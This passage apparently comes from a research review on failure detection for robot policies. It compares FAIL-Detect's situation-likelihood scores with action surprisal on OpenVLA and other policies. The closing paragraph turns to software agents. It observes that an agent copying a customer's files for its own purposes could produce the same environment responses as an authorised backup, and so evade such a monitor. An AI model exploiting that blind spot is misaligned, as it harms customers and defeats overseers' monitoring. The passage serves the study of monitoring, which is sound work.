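Each $D_j$ comes from the most extreme step of a run, so $\alpha$ limits the proportion of successful runs that raise any alarm, however many steps they have. This guarantee holds only if new successful runs are statistically interchangeable with the ones used for calibration. Replacing a constant threshold with a varying one raised the learned detector's balanced accuracy on familiar tasks from 0.73 to 0.89 for a policy called π₀, but hardly changed it for OpenVLA.

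Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found logpZO the best overall. Scores a network learned from successful runs were mostly more reliable than scores calculated directly, such as the smoothness of the robot's planned movements. In simulation and on real robots, FAIL-Detect was more accurate and faster than the best earlier methods, including one that checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent.

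On the real robots, the tasks were folding a towel and wiping up a spill. In some folding runs, a person pulled the towel away partway through. In others, the towel started out crumpled with a spatula beside it, which never happened in training, and the robot usually failed. Those runs suit a detector of unfamiliar situations, because unfamiliarity and failure mostly went together. In the wiping task, the experimenters used a green towel, although the training data had only white and grey ones. A more capable robot might wipe up the spill just as well with the green towel, and an alarm would then be false, like MOOD's alarms for harmless Swahili.

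### Action surprisal against situation likelihood

FAIL-Detect's results favour scoring the situation, but none of its nine scores was the surprisal of an action under the robot's own policy. The OpenVLA experiment included both kinds of score. On familiar tasks, a version of logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.658, compared with 0.506 for mean surprisal. On new tasks, it was only slightly ahead of the better surprisal score, at 0.545 compared with 0.525.

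This comparison is also imperfect, because the experimenters applied logpZO to the policy's internal activations instead of its observations and subtracted the score of a second model fitted to failed runs. With the other policies, including those on the real arm, that version scored between 0.618 and 0.895, and the learned detector scored higher every time.

For robots on familiar tasks, the likelihood of the situation seems to be the better signal of failure, and examples of failure improve detection further. Applying this to software agents would mean scoring the likelihood of the environment's responses, which is the part of a trajectory's probability that is least informative about the agent's conduct. A string of error messages is good evidence that an agent is failing, but an agent that copies a customer's files for its own purposes may get the same responses as one the customer asked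 to make a backup.
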